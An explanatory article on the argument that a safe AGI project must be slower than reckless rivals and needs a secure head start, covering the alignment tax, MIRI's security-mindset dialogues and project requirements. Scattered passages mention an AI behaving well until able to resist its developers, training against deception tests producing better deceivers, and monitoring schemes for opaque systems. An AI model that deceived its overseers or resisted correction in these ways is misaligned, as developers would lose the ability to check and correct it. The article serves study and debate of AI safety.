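# The argument that a safe AGI project must be slower and needs a lead over its rivals

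## What the argument claims and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Since the early 2010s, a fairly small group of researchers and writers has argued over whether a developer who takes full care with such a system could ever finish before one who does not. The best-known pessimistic answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. He expects a careful project to take much longer than a reckless one, and so to need a long head start.

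The argument is that safety work adds development time, and rivals who skip it will not wait for projects that do it. If an AGI built without that work arrives first, it could kill everyone. A careful project therefore needs a lead at least as long as the delay its safety work causes.

The argument treats AGI development like a race between two plumbers laying gas pipe to the same row of houses, where whoever turns the gas on first wins the contract for the street. They have the same tools and drawings, but one pressure-tests every joint before moving to the next, while the other opens the valve as soon as the pipe is laid. If an untested joint leaks, the explosion destroys the whole street, including the careful plumber's work. Testing therefore protects the street only if the careful plumber started early enough to finish first. In a real town an inspector could stop the job, but the argument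 assumes that AGI has no such inspector.

### The reasoning step by step

The step about time concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when it is very capable. Yudkowsky compares two imagined developers who have the same ideas about how to build AGI and similar computing power. The careful project hurries where it can but keeps a reasonable chance of success, while the corner-cutting project skips whatever it can. He expects the careful one to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The comparison leaves out differences in talent and money, so a careful project might easily beat a slow or poorly funded rival and still lose to an equally matched one that cuts corners.

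Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be very powerful and transformative. Each team then has a reason to finish first rather than wait for the others, even if that means skimping on safety precautions. The researchers looked for the model's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Such a model shows what the teams have an incentive to do, but real companies may behave better or worse. The problem arises even among well-meaning rivals if one of them thinks the danger is small, or trusts itself with AGI more than it trusts the others.

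In most industries, a careless winner hurts mainly itself and its customers, but writers at MIRI expect an unaligned AGI to hurt everyone, for two main reasons. First, they hold that an AI's intelligence and its goals can vary independently (the "orthogonality thesis"), so a system does not become well-meaning simply by becoming more capable. Second, they take seriously an idea that *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces to the mathematician I. J. Good. He proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. If that happened to an unaligned system, its developer might not get a second attempt. Yudkowsky accordingly sets a low standard for success in *AGI Ruin* (2022), asking only for a significant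 chance that anybody survives. A reader who rejects the claim that an unaligned AGI would be catastrophic can also reject the argument's conclusion, because a reckless rival finishing first would then be little more than a commercial loss.

Suppose, for illustration, that a corner-cutting project needs four years to reach AGI from a given state of knowledge and a careful project needs six. To finish first, the careful project must reach that state of knowledge more than two years before its rival. It also needs time to use what it has built, since an aligned AGI in one laboratory does nothing by itself to stop an unaligned one from appearing in another. If care adds *d* years and using the result takes *u* years, a safe lead must exceed *d* + *u* years.

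People in this debate call the sacrifices that safety requires the "alignment tax." On LessWrong, a discussion forum that hosted much of the argument, the entry for the term counts the extra money, developer time and computing power needed to build an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one, along with any lost performance. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, developers give up nothing by aligning a system, so they have no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between unaligned AI and none. According to the entry, the real tax is probably somewhere between these extremes.

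Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align AI built with methods much like today's machine learning, without waiting for a new insight into the nature of intelligence. Researchers who think this is possible can start work on current systems, years before anyone builds an AGI.

### How the debate developed

The worry about speed began as an objection to MIRI's own plans. In its early years MIRI was called the Singularity Institute (SI), and its researchers hoped to find a mathematical theory of safe, or "Friendly", AGI and build a system based on it before anyone else built one without it. In January 2013 Joshua Fox, writing with Kaj Sotala in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, pointed out that SI led on the theory because almost no one else was working on it, but that nothing suggested it would also lead in building AGI. Other teams had big, messy designs, such as the open-source AGI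 project OpenCog, and would use any imperfect technique that worked. Fox wrote that one of these teams would win the race because safety did not constrain them.

Some of SI's people had told Fox that searching for a safe design would make SI faster, since it would force them to settle basic questions of architecture that everybody else was getting wrong. Fox doubted this, because even a perfect theory would need many practical compromises before it ran on a real machine. He wanted some effort to go into imperfect safety measures for imperfect systems. As a rough calculation, he preferred a 40 percent chance of a 40 percent promise of safety to a 10 percent chance of complete safety (16 percent against 10 when multiplied out). He allowed that the slow and pure approach might be right, even with poor odds, if the first AGI was certain to improve itself beyond control almost at once.

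Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more about difficulty than speed. He argued that an AI that rewrites itself a billion times must not have even a tiny independent chance of corrupting its goals at each rewrite, because those chances accumulate towards certainty. If the risk is one in a hundred million per rewrite, for example, the odds that its goals survive a billion rewrites are about 1 in 22,000. He thought that a plan that looked 40 percent safe to its designers would usually have no chance at all, and that only people who held themselves to a stricter standard would think far enough to notice. Fox's claim and Yudkowsky's together make up much of the later argument that the safe design is slower and that no quicker design is good enough.

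Four years later Yudkowsky was himself defending the idea of a speed penalty, on a page for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates the page to 22 February 2017. He had in mind readers who accepted that intelligence and goals are independent but still doubted that an aligned AGI would take much longer to build. He had not expected the argument to stall at that point.

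That November, Yudkowsky applied these ideas in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a reply to an AI researcher who had asked what qualities a good AGI project would have. His list included the ability to keep research secret, security strong enough to keep out foreign intelligence agencies, and resources sufficient for a "1+ year lead over less cautious competing projects". He knew of no existing project that qualified. In the same month he published two dialogues on what he calls security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail under pressure and designing out whole classes of failure in advance. He did not post the list on LessWrong until 30 May 2022, with reminders that it dated from 2017.

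The phrase "alignment tax" dates from after that list was written but before it was published. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used it on 29 August 2019 in a talk in San Francisco at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* gives the talk as the first attested use and notes that Christiano attributed the idea to Yudkowsky. An earlier use may turn up, but the attribution fits the record, since Yudkowsky's 2017 page contains the idea of extra time but not the word "tax". Christiano described a possible tension between "having the AI that's robustly trying to do what I want" and having one that is competent, and the tax measures the gap between the two.

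Christiano posted the slides as *AI alignment landscape* in October 2019. They divide the problem of making AI go well into alignment, competence, and coping with the effects of AI. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that Christiano applies the tax only to alignment. So the term, as Christiano introduced it, does not cover all the work a prudent developer might do. For example, making a system more reliable at its tasks falls under competence.

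The new word also changed the question slightly. Yudkowsky had asked how much later a careful project would finish, while Christiano asked what anyone could do about the tax. He distinguished two approaches. One is to find ways of paying the tax, which according to the EA Forum means persuading individual developers to accept it or helping groups of them coordinate so that they can. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that developers can already align or by making the remaining kinds easier to align. His own research took the second approach. Asya Bergal (2019), reporting on a conversation with him that September, wrote that Christiano wanted aligned AIs that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI had the less ambitious goal of building a narrow aligned AI without destroying the world.

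Machine-learning researchers soon took up the term, often for a loss that is easier to measure than calendar time. Wiktionary quotes Ouyang and colleagues, who in 2022 wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it encourages people to use unaligned models that are more capable at the tasks in question. Wiktionary itself defines the term only as a reduction in an AI's capabilities, which is narrower than LessWrong's definition. A claim that the tax is low may therefore be about test scores, in which case it does not address Yudkowsky's claim about time.

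By 2021 Yudkowsky no longer thought a lead would be enough. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), an anonymous participant asked whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties, and he answered that it was technical. Even if a handful of projects coordinated well, he said, they would have no means of stopping an outsider from building a lethal AGI "3 months or 2 years later".

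He and Christiano argued at length that autumn about takeoff speeds, meaning how abruptly AI would go from modest to overwhelming abilities. The EA Forum's *Paul Christiano* page lists the exchange under 22 November 2021. A lead of a few months matters more when progress comes in jumps. *AGI Ruin* followed in June 2022, directly after the old list of project requirements in the same series of posts. By 19 June, Christiano had replied with a list of his agreements and disagreements.

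In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that alignment is possible in principle. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On this account, a safe project would spend much of its extra time finding out which ideas work, and only a modest part of it writing the code.

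### Four positions

People who take the argument seriously now disagree about what to do about the head start. In 2017, Yudkowsky held that one closed, secure and unusually careful project should get far enough ahead to finish its safety work and then use its AGI to keep anyone else from building a dangerous one. Christiano and others in prosaic alignment want to do so much of the safety work early, and make safety so small a burden, that competing developers will adopt it and nobody will need a lead. Another group accepts that safety takes time and wants a responsible developer to gain a lead at the frontier, then use it to slow down for safety work when its systems become dangerous. Others want to slow or halt every developer at once. One reason, given in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, is that research into how AI systems work is likely to reveal how to make them more capable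 before it reveals how to align them, so work on capabilities would have to stop in the meantime.

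## The case that an aligned AGI takes longer to build

### The proposition

Yudkowsky stated his claim about the careful and corner-cutting projects as a proposition that Arbital readers could vote on. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) specifies that the careful project must keep its chance of success above 25% and end with an aligned advanced AI, while its equally equipped rival builds an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on its abilities. Yudkowsky measures the extra 50% or two years in serial time, which is calendar time taken by steps that must follow one another, so adding workers does not shorten it. He expects a delay of at least this size ordinarily, but not in every case.

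If the corner-cutting project needs *T* years, the careful one therefore needs at least *T* + min(*T*/2, 2) years.

| Corner-cutting project | Smallest delay | Careful project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 2 years | 12 years |

The two limits are equal when the rival project takes four years. For Yudkowsky to be right, the careful project has to take at least 50% longer than a rival that needs less time than that, or at least two years longer than a rival that needs more. If the rival needs ten years, two more years is only 20% longer.

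Yudkowsky does not say when to start measuring development time, and the choice changes how long the delay must be for the proposition to be true. Suppose two projects work in the same way until a year before the reckless one finishes. If we measure from the point where they diverge, the proposition is true if the safe project finishes at least six months after the reckless one. If we start nine years earlier, the delay must be at least two years.

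### What other engineering projects suggest

Much of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from other kinds of engineering. He lists six demands that people make of a system, and he believes that a strong version of any one of them normally adds at least 50% to development time:

- safety of any kind
- working properly in a new situation that nobody can test in advance
- withstanding strong physical forces
- avoiding a single catastrophic failure
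- withstanding a powerful search for good results, which can push the system into states its designers never pictured
- matching the complicated details of what a user wants

An aligned AGI would face nearly all of these at once. A comment on the page adds that a system facing even two of them would need extraordinary luck to avoid the extra 50% in development time.

Yudkowsky's examples include a space probe, which needs a lot of checking before launch because nobody can repair it afterward. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at about 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, keep their codebase smaller than those of the larger Linux projects, and Yudkowsky guesses that they spend well over 50% more time approving each piece of code. He also thinks surgery on people takes at least 50% longer than surgery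 on large plants would if surgeons were allowed to kill a tenth of the plants.

These comparisons make it plausible that care takes time, but they are weak evidence for the 50% figure. Yudkowsky gives no development times for any of them, and he qualifies several with "probably". The NASA figure is a cost, and spending 100 times as much on each line of code does not take 100 times as long, because much of the money can pay for people working in parallel. His explanation of where the time goes is more convincing. A careful team builds extra parts, enforces some rules across the whole system, waits longer for approval, tests for longer, and gives up shortcuts that would be fine if an explosion did not matter.

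Yudkowsky also thinks people underestimate alignment because they underestimate most projects. He recalls an experiment that asked students how their work would go in the best case and in the average case. Their answers to the two questions were indistinguishable, and the work usually went slightly worse than their worst case. Early AI researchers made a similar mistake when they gave computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. He suggests asking a project manager whether a team could add a critical feature that affects every part of a program, and make it highly reliable, in only 10% more time than a team that left the feature out and took every shortcut.

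This correction for optimism helps his case less than it seems to, because the corner-cutting project will also run into surprises. Suppose it plans to take 20 months and the careful project plans to take 22. If both overrun by half, they finish in 30 and 33 months, and the careful one still takes only 10% longer. The percentage grows only if the surprises fall mainly on the safety work. That may well happen, because safety work is newer and has to succeed in conditions nobody can test, but the students' experiment gives no evidence either way.

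### Where the extra time would go

Yudkowsky points out that builders who succeeded without fully understanding what they were building usually made it far stronger than necessary. Some Roman bridges have stood for 2,000 years, probably much longer than they were required to. The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. If engineers had known in advance that the O-rings were the weak part, they could have strengthened those and left the rest alone. Nobody knows which part of an AGI will fail, so a careful team has to strengthen all of it. On this reasoning, the delay comes largely from ignorance, and a team with a good theory of its own system could drop many of the precautions. Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to have such a theory if AGI arrives soon.

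He then lists ways he imagines caution would slow a project. Some safe designs would send every "major" event inside the system to a person for approval. If the AI produced 200 such events a day and the staff could judge only 50, the project would run at a quarter of its possible speed, no matter how many computers it had.

Limits on self-improvement would also slow a careful project. It would let the AI optimise only small pieces of itself that are fairly safe and that nobody needs to understand in full. The programmers would have to build by hand what a reckless project gets by letting the AI improve itself. The delay grows as the AI gets better at improving itself, because the reckless project can leave more of the work to it.

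The programmers also need to see how the system's most trusted parts function, so they cannot just use a large neural network for them. They have to build extra parts for monitoring, which might include a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the main one. They cannot rent computers from Amazon, because they do not trust Amazon with the code and do not want the AI in close contact with the internet. Before the AI acts, they talk with it at length about what it expects to happen, while colleagues slow the AI down and inspect its internal reasoning. When something strange happens, they stop and find the cause, whereas a reckless team would try patches until the system ran again.

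Yudkowsky expects anyone with a concrete plan for alignment to have a list of precautions that take substantial extra effort, though he does not insist on these particular items. He also expects one of the important ideas on that list to take several times as much work as planned.

### Copying a fast and careful method

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the second of Yudkowsky's two dialogues from November 2017, Coral, who knows computer security, tells Amber, an investor in a drone company, that "security takes time". Coral gives the same minimum delay as the Arbital proposition and calls it a very optimistic lower bound. Amber asks whether good security practices might make a team's work so much cleaner that it reaches the market first. Coral answers that the checks take time, and that anyone with access to a fast, careful method can make it faster by dropping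 the precautions.

Suppose a new method lets a careful team build AGI in 30 months, including six months of checks that matter only for safety. A rival with the same method can skip those checks and finish in 24 months. If someone improves the method so that the checks take a week, the rival still finishes a week earlier. Coral's argument therefore shows that the careful team will not be faster, but not how much slower it will be. For the 50% figure, Yudkowsky relies on his engineering comparisons and his list of things that add time.

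Even the claim that the aligned project is slower, rather than faster, depends on its rival knowing its methods. The proposition assumes that both projects have the same ideas about capabilities, but a real project might keep its methods secret. People at the Singularity Institute told Joshua Fox that searching for a safe design would make them faster. They were hoping for an advantage that other teams did not have.

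The argument also depends on some of the work being necessary only for safety. If a check also catches faults that would stop the AI from working, a rival who skips it will lose time later dealing with those faults. Amber makes a similar point when she asks why careless engineers can produce working software at all. Coral replies that they fix the bugs that show up in ordinary testing, then ship the product with the holes that appear only when somebody looks for them.

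How far a careful AGI project falls behind a reckless one depends largely on how many alignment failures also make the product worse. A chatbot that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so even a reckless company has to fix it and does part of the alignment work. But an AI that behaved well only until it was strong enough to resist its developers would sell well until then. If most alignment failures are like the chatbot's, the careful project will not be far behind.

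### Discoveries that could force a redesign

In July 2017 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, listed ways a leading project might use up its head start. He imagined a team that had worked out how to build a system good at general learning, mostly by extending the neural networks of the day and training them with rewards. The system was not yet dangerous, but the team could have it improving itself within a year if they ignored the consequences. Soares came up with 17 groups of things the team might discover that would make them stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system.

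In one scenario, the team wants an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about something forbidden. The programmers may find its thoughts too opaque to classify, or scattered across many interacting parts. If the system controls its own internal language, that language may change faster than their tools can track. They then have to rebuild the system to collect the right data without slowing everything down intolerably.

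In another example, the team tries to stop the system from reasoning about a whole subject. A ban on thinking about how to deceive people might also leave it unable to ask its programmers clarifying questions. In a stranger version, the team bans thinking about geopolitics and the system stops thinking altogether. The programmers later discover that a vital component had been managing an internal resource by having another component answer hypothetical questions about geopolitics.

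The team might also find that the system is easy to trick or blackmail, even though their plan for using it would expose it to hostile people. Soares expected that making it resistant would take many months.

He thought that finding such a problem would be only half the work. A team could keep removing symptoms until its detectors stopped going off, and still have an unsafe AI. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, describes a similar trap in current practice. Developers sometimes test whether an AI will deceive them by putting it in a simulated situation where it has a reason to. If they then train the AI to pass such tests, they may also be training it to deceive them better, which hides the failure. A careful team therefore cannot use the quick fix and has to spend longer looking for the cause.

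Soares's list makes delays of many months easy to picture, but he didn't say how likely they are. He later warned that the list was narrow, just the first things that had come to one person's mind on a particular day, and worried that readers would take it as a fair sample of the difficulties. He wrote that the real problem is "earlier and more embarrassing". He pictured a team whose tools give it glimpses of the AI's thoughts, which are plainly about killing everyone. The team can do nothing, because nobody understands the system well enough to change its goals. One commenter on the list suggested that such a team might use up its whole lead in brainstorming sessions.

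A team can estimate the delay if it knows what to rebuild, but not if it has no workable idea. Yudkowsky's remark in *AGI Ruin* that a textbook from the future would cut the job to six months also suggests that the delay depends on what the team already knows. The 2017 proposition assumes that both projects have the same ideas about capabilities, but it doesn't specify how much the careful project already knows about alignment. That project's delay could be short if earlier researchers have solved most of the alignment problem, and very long if they have not.

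### Trained networks and the engineering analogy

Several of the time-consuming precautions that Yudkowsky listed in 2017 depend on programmers assembling an AGI from parts whose functions they know. He imagined, for example, that "major" goals might draw on every field of knowledge while "minor" goals stayed within one. Today's leading developers train very large networks and do not write down separate goals for separate parts, so they cannot take these precautions in the form he described. The OpenBSD comparison has a similar weakness, because OpenBSD's reviewers can read the code, while a trained network's behavior depends mostly on billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

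These delays might disappear, because nobody will build an AGI in that way. Or a careful project might have to give up today's networks and find a more transparent design, which could take far longer than two years. MIRI's writers lean towards the second possibility, since they expect attempts to align systems as opaque as today's to fail. The other delays apply to trained networks too, since a careful developer can still wait for human approval, build a second AI to inspect the first, keep its work off other companies' computers, and stop when something looks wrong.

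In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the engineering comparisons mislead because machine learning is not much like rocket science or computer security. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, and lose little performance. They can also stitch different models together without retraining them. Doubling a model's size while changing nothing else usually works, whereas doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks at random would blow it up. If Pope is right, a careful team could find out what works by trial and error, and would not need NASA's many layers of approval.

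His examples show that a network still performs well after rough handling, but not that it would keep the same motives in a situation unlike its training. Yudkowsky expects meeting this kind of requirement to take extra time.

Pope also argues that training an AI is unlike defending a system against adversaries. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time does not become less effective in this way, because nothing in the training process is trying to defeat it. In response to the objection that a security problem is one where the system is "thinking back", he agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but said that the mathematics of training is not. So the two sides disagree about whether developers can get an AI's values right before it is clever enough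 to work against them. If developers can do this, they need much less of the kind of care that OpenBSD takes.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) takes a position between these two. Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built instruments for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. The instruments worked on the first real attempt. Engineers on such projects know exactly what the device has to do, and they check detailed models of how it works against many tests.

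An AGI that could found and run a company would have no such specification. Byrnes points out that in 1994 nobody could have told Jeff Bezos how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because the idea did not exist. Yet Byrnes regards the engineers' methods as the bare minimum for getting something right the first time in a very new situation. If he is right, the comparison with space probes may understate how long a careful AGI project would take, because probe builders start with knowledge that AGI developers lack.

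Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had written in 2021 that adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages setting out how an AI should behave in different uses and how much error to accept. A commenter on Byrnes's post noted that laboratories already write such long specifications for chatbots. Another commenter proposed aiming for very high reliability, such as 99.99% success, on narrow tasks. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain.

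A third commenter, who had worked on large systems for cloud providers, reported that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement is far harder than the last. The team has to spend more money and give up features, and it can no longer change things quickly. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on the level of safety the careful project aims for.

Even Yudkowsky's careful project would be very risky by industrial standards. MIRI's reliability engineer estimates that oil and gas companies routinely accept, from a single source, at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above three in a million. A project with a 25% chance of success has a 75% chance of failure, and if failure kills everyone, that risk is 250,000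 times Compton's limit. A project that met his limit would need far more time than Yudkowsky's minimum, if it could finish at all. The engineer doubts that anyone can reach that standard for AI, and concedes that the usual methods of risk assessment mostly fail for systems smarter than people.

Extra time might also add very little safety. A commenter on the LessWrong post *High Reliability Orgs and AI Companies* argued that checklists help in aviation and medicine because people understand those fields well, which is mostly not true of AI research. Companies that import expensive practices that do not fit may get used to ignoring them. A project could then be slow without being safe, and outsiders could infer little about its chances of being safe from its longer schedule.

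Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the comparisons are imperfect. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, grants that some features of alignment make it easier than building a nuclear power plant, though they think the plant is far simpler to manage overall. The comparison with space probes is also imperfect because, as Adler points out in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an agency that crashes a Mars lander can try again with a few more years and hundreds of millions of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that developers can test their ideas only while the AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas have to work the first time it is strong enough.

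The proposition also lets the careful project finish when it has an aligned advanced AI, which might be a limited system for particular tasks, while the reckless project must reach unlimited superintelligence. If it takes a long time to get from a limited system to superintelligence, stopping early offsets some of the time the careful project spends on safety. The saving is small if an AGI can improve itself very quickly, as writers at MIRI expect.

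No real company is quite as reckless as a project that does no alignment work, because a company that sells an AI has to make it follow instructions. Suppose a project that did none of the safety work would need four years to build AGI, a careful project would need six, and a company that did half of the safety work would need five. To finish at the same time as the company, the careful project would need a head start of one year, rather than the two it would need against the reckless project. The company's AI might still be just as dangerous as the reckless project's.

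## The closed and secure project that the argument calls for

A head start lasts only while rivals cannot copy what the leader has learned. If a careful project begins two years ahead and its code leaks after one, its rivals get the ideas it spent that year finding. Yudkowsky's 2017 list of project requirements therefore covers much more than research skill, and describes an organisation that could keep its lead and would know how to use it. He thought security mindset, a way of thinking he borrowed from computer security, was the hardest thing for such an organisation to acquire.

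### Security mindset and ordinary paranoia

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is the first of the two dialogues between Coral, the security professional, and Amber, the investor. Coral distinguishes the skill of ordinary paranoia from that of security mindset. Ordinary paranoia means imagining how somebody might attack a system and blocking each attack. Security mindset means finding the assumptions that the system's safety depends on and redesigning it to need fewer of them.

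Her example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer worries that an attacker will read the password file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting the file too. Coral replies that the computer must then keep the decryption key somewhere, and an attacker can go after the key. Seven keys in seven places would hardly help, because an attacker who can read the disk can probably read them all. A better design stores only a "one-way hash" of each password, a scrambled version that the computer cannot turn back into the password. To check a password, the computer scrambles what the user types and compares the two results. The designers no longer have to assume that nobody can read the file, although they still protect it in case the hash turns out to be weak.

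Ordinary testing is a poor substitute for this kind of thinking. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has roughly 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a random input has a 1 in 10^2300 chance of triggering the fault. Even at a billion random inputs a second, the fault would almost certainly never appear, but an attacker who understands the program can search for the bad inputs directly.

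Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to an AI that might improve itself overnight while nobody was watching. He proposed measuring its rate of improvement, and someone answered that such a fast gain seemed unlikely. He replied that the design should not depend on that guess. He wanted the system to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer checked it, so that it would be safe whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond.

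In the second dialogue, Amber has invested in a drone company whose head, Mr. Topaz, has given little thought to security. She hopes an expert could advise him. Coral expects this to fail because an adviser has to win a separate argument for each precaution. Mr. Topaz worries that competitors will reach the market first, so he will resist starting again in another programming language or having a board review every change to the code. Coral thinks the person with security mindset must be at least a cofounder, whom the other founders trust.

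Finding that person is also difficult. Coral cites the start-up investor Paul Graham, whose "Design Paradox" is that executives without good taste in design cannot tell which designers have it. Similarly, a leader who lacks security mindset may hire someone who merely talks well about risk.

Coral's evidence that security mindset is rare is fairly weak. She points to well-funded websites that require capitals and punctuation in passwords, which does little to make the passwords hard to guess. But a programmer may choose that rule just because it is easy to check. The computer scientist Tadayoshi Kohno has tried to teach security mindset to students, and if this works, a good adviser could do more than Coral expects.

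### The logistic success curve

Amber thinks it would be worth raising the drone company's chance of success from 0% to 10%. Coral answers that help usually multiplies the odds rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. She puts the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1. Some tactful advice might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%.

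The same fivefold improvement does much more for a project with better prospects:

| Odds of failure before | Chance of success before | Odds of failure after | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | 200,000 to 1 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 200 to 1 | 0.5% |
| 17 to 3 | 15% | 17 to 15 | 47% |

Plotting the chance of success against the logarithm of the odds gives an S-shaped "logistic" curve, flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. To get from odds of a million to one against to a 15% chance, a project would need between seven and eight fivefold improvements in its odds. Coral concludes that people should give up on projects at the bottom of the curve and work on ones that already have a reasonable chance.

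The arithmetic is sound, but the million-to-one figure is a fictional character's guess about a fictional company, with no calculation behind it. Someone who thought that today's leading AI developers had a 15% chance would conclude the opposite from the same curve, because modest help to them would be very valuable. Even the tiny gain at the bottom of the curve matters when everyone's life is at stake, since four extra chances in a million of saving eight billion people would save 32,000 lives on average. Coral's advice is still right if the same effort would do more good elsewhere, but that depends on a better project existing.

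### Six requirements for an adequate project

Yudkowsky graded projects on six dimensions. For each, the table gives a level he considered an improvement but still inadequate, and the level he considered adequate.

| Dimension | Better, but inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | A contract gives control of the technology to the researchers who understand alignment, and not to the board | Everyone in command, including the board, understands the danger. The board accepts that technical leaders may erase the AI if it suddenly decides to release the code |
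| Closure | One group inside the project keeps its work secret, with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and staff see only what they need |
| Opsec (operational security) | An amateur cannot steal the code, and staff in the secret group sign confidentiality agreements | Major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort. Staff pass government-style screening, and the AGI runs on guarded computers with no outside connection |
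| Commitment to the common good | Leaders openly favour being kind to people and would release a cancer cure | Leaders commit to a long-run future based on what humanity would want on reflection, and put avoiding catastrophe first |
| Alignment mindset | Leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort | A technical lead with full security mindset has almost unlimited authority, and the team tracks whether its written safety assumptions are true |
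| Resources | The project can reach an unusual goal a year early if the strongest rival does not try | The project is two years ahead, and rivals might not catch up even if they tried |

On this argument, a safe AGI project needs closure and operational security to keep its lead. Closure stops ideas from getting out through papers, conversations and staff who see no harm in sharing them, while operational security protects against thieves and spies. If security were poor, rivals could use the project's research, however good its researchers were.

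Yudkowsky thought that even a partial leak could be fatal. If the main ideas and lessons leaked from a project that was on course to build an alignable AGI, he expected others could build an unalignable one with 10% of the labour and in less time. If the careful project employed 500 people for four years, for example, it would use 2,000 person-years. A tenth of that is 200 person-years, which a team of 100 could supply in two years, and many companies could afford a team of that size.

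He does not explain how he arrived at 10%. A leak would plausibly save a rival a lot of work, since the rival would not have to repeat the failed experiments. It would save less if most of the work lay in training and running the system, because knowing the right idea shortens that work less.

The timing of a leak also matters, because Yudkowsky expects at least one year in which the AGI is powerful enough to destroy the world but the project cannot yet align it well enough for it to stop others from doing so. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards and run the AGI at full power. If several governments obtained the code, he expects that each would fear the others and at least one would get the alignment question wrong. If developers could align each system by the time it became dangerous, there would be no such year, and a stolen copy would be less likely to cause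 an immediate catastrophe.

These requirements also make it hard to build a good project by merging existing ones. If a project that screens its staff joins one that relies on confidentiality agreements, some of the combined staff will be unscreened. Yudkowsky also warned against persuading another rich organisation or government to start an AGI project, because by default it would lack alignment mindset and become one more competitor.

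For the same reason, he advised against pursuing some levels above "adequate". Military-grade security, for example, would require the help of a state, and he did not trust any organisation with military forces to command an AGI. He called it unrealistic to expect a single worldwide project with ten extra years for alignment. His requirements therefore conflict, since the institutions best at keeping secrets are among those he least wanted in charge.

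In 2017 Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought, might have a chance if it closed off its research, improved its security, and somehow acquired alignment mindset. He considered only himself and Paul Christiano to be anywhere near the required level of that mindset, though he also named Nate Soares as someone whose judgement a project would need to trust. Outsiders cannot easily check this assessment, and Yudkowsky himself said that most people could not recognise the skill if they saw it.

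### MIRI's experiment with secrecy

MIRI applied some of this thinking to itself in November 2018, when its *2018 Update* (2018), by Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares explained the risk of publishing with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result, so users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and an alignment idea of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, though nobody could have foreseen this when the theory was new. MIRI could not tell in advance which example its own ideas would resemble.

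Secrecy was also supposed to help the researchers work faster. Some had been avoiding whole lines of thought that might lead to dangerous ideas, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Researchers would spend less time explaining half-formed work to people who were unlikely to use it.

Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and judge their work, would get less criticism from outsiders, and would have less to show donors. It would also do less to speed up other researchers' work in the field. He still predicted a significant net gain in speed. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's decision useful because the field would learn from its consequences. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and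 security concerns to reduce what it published.

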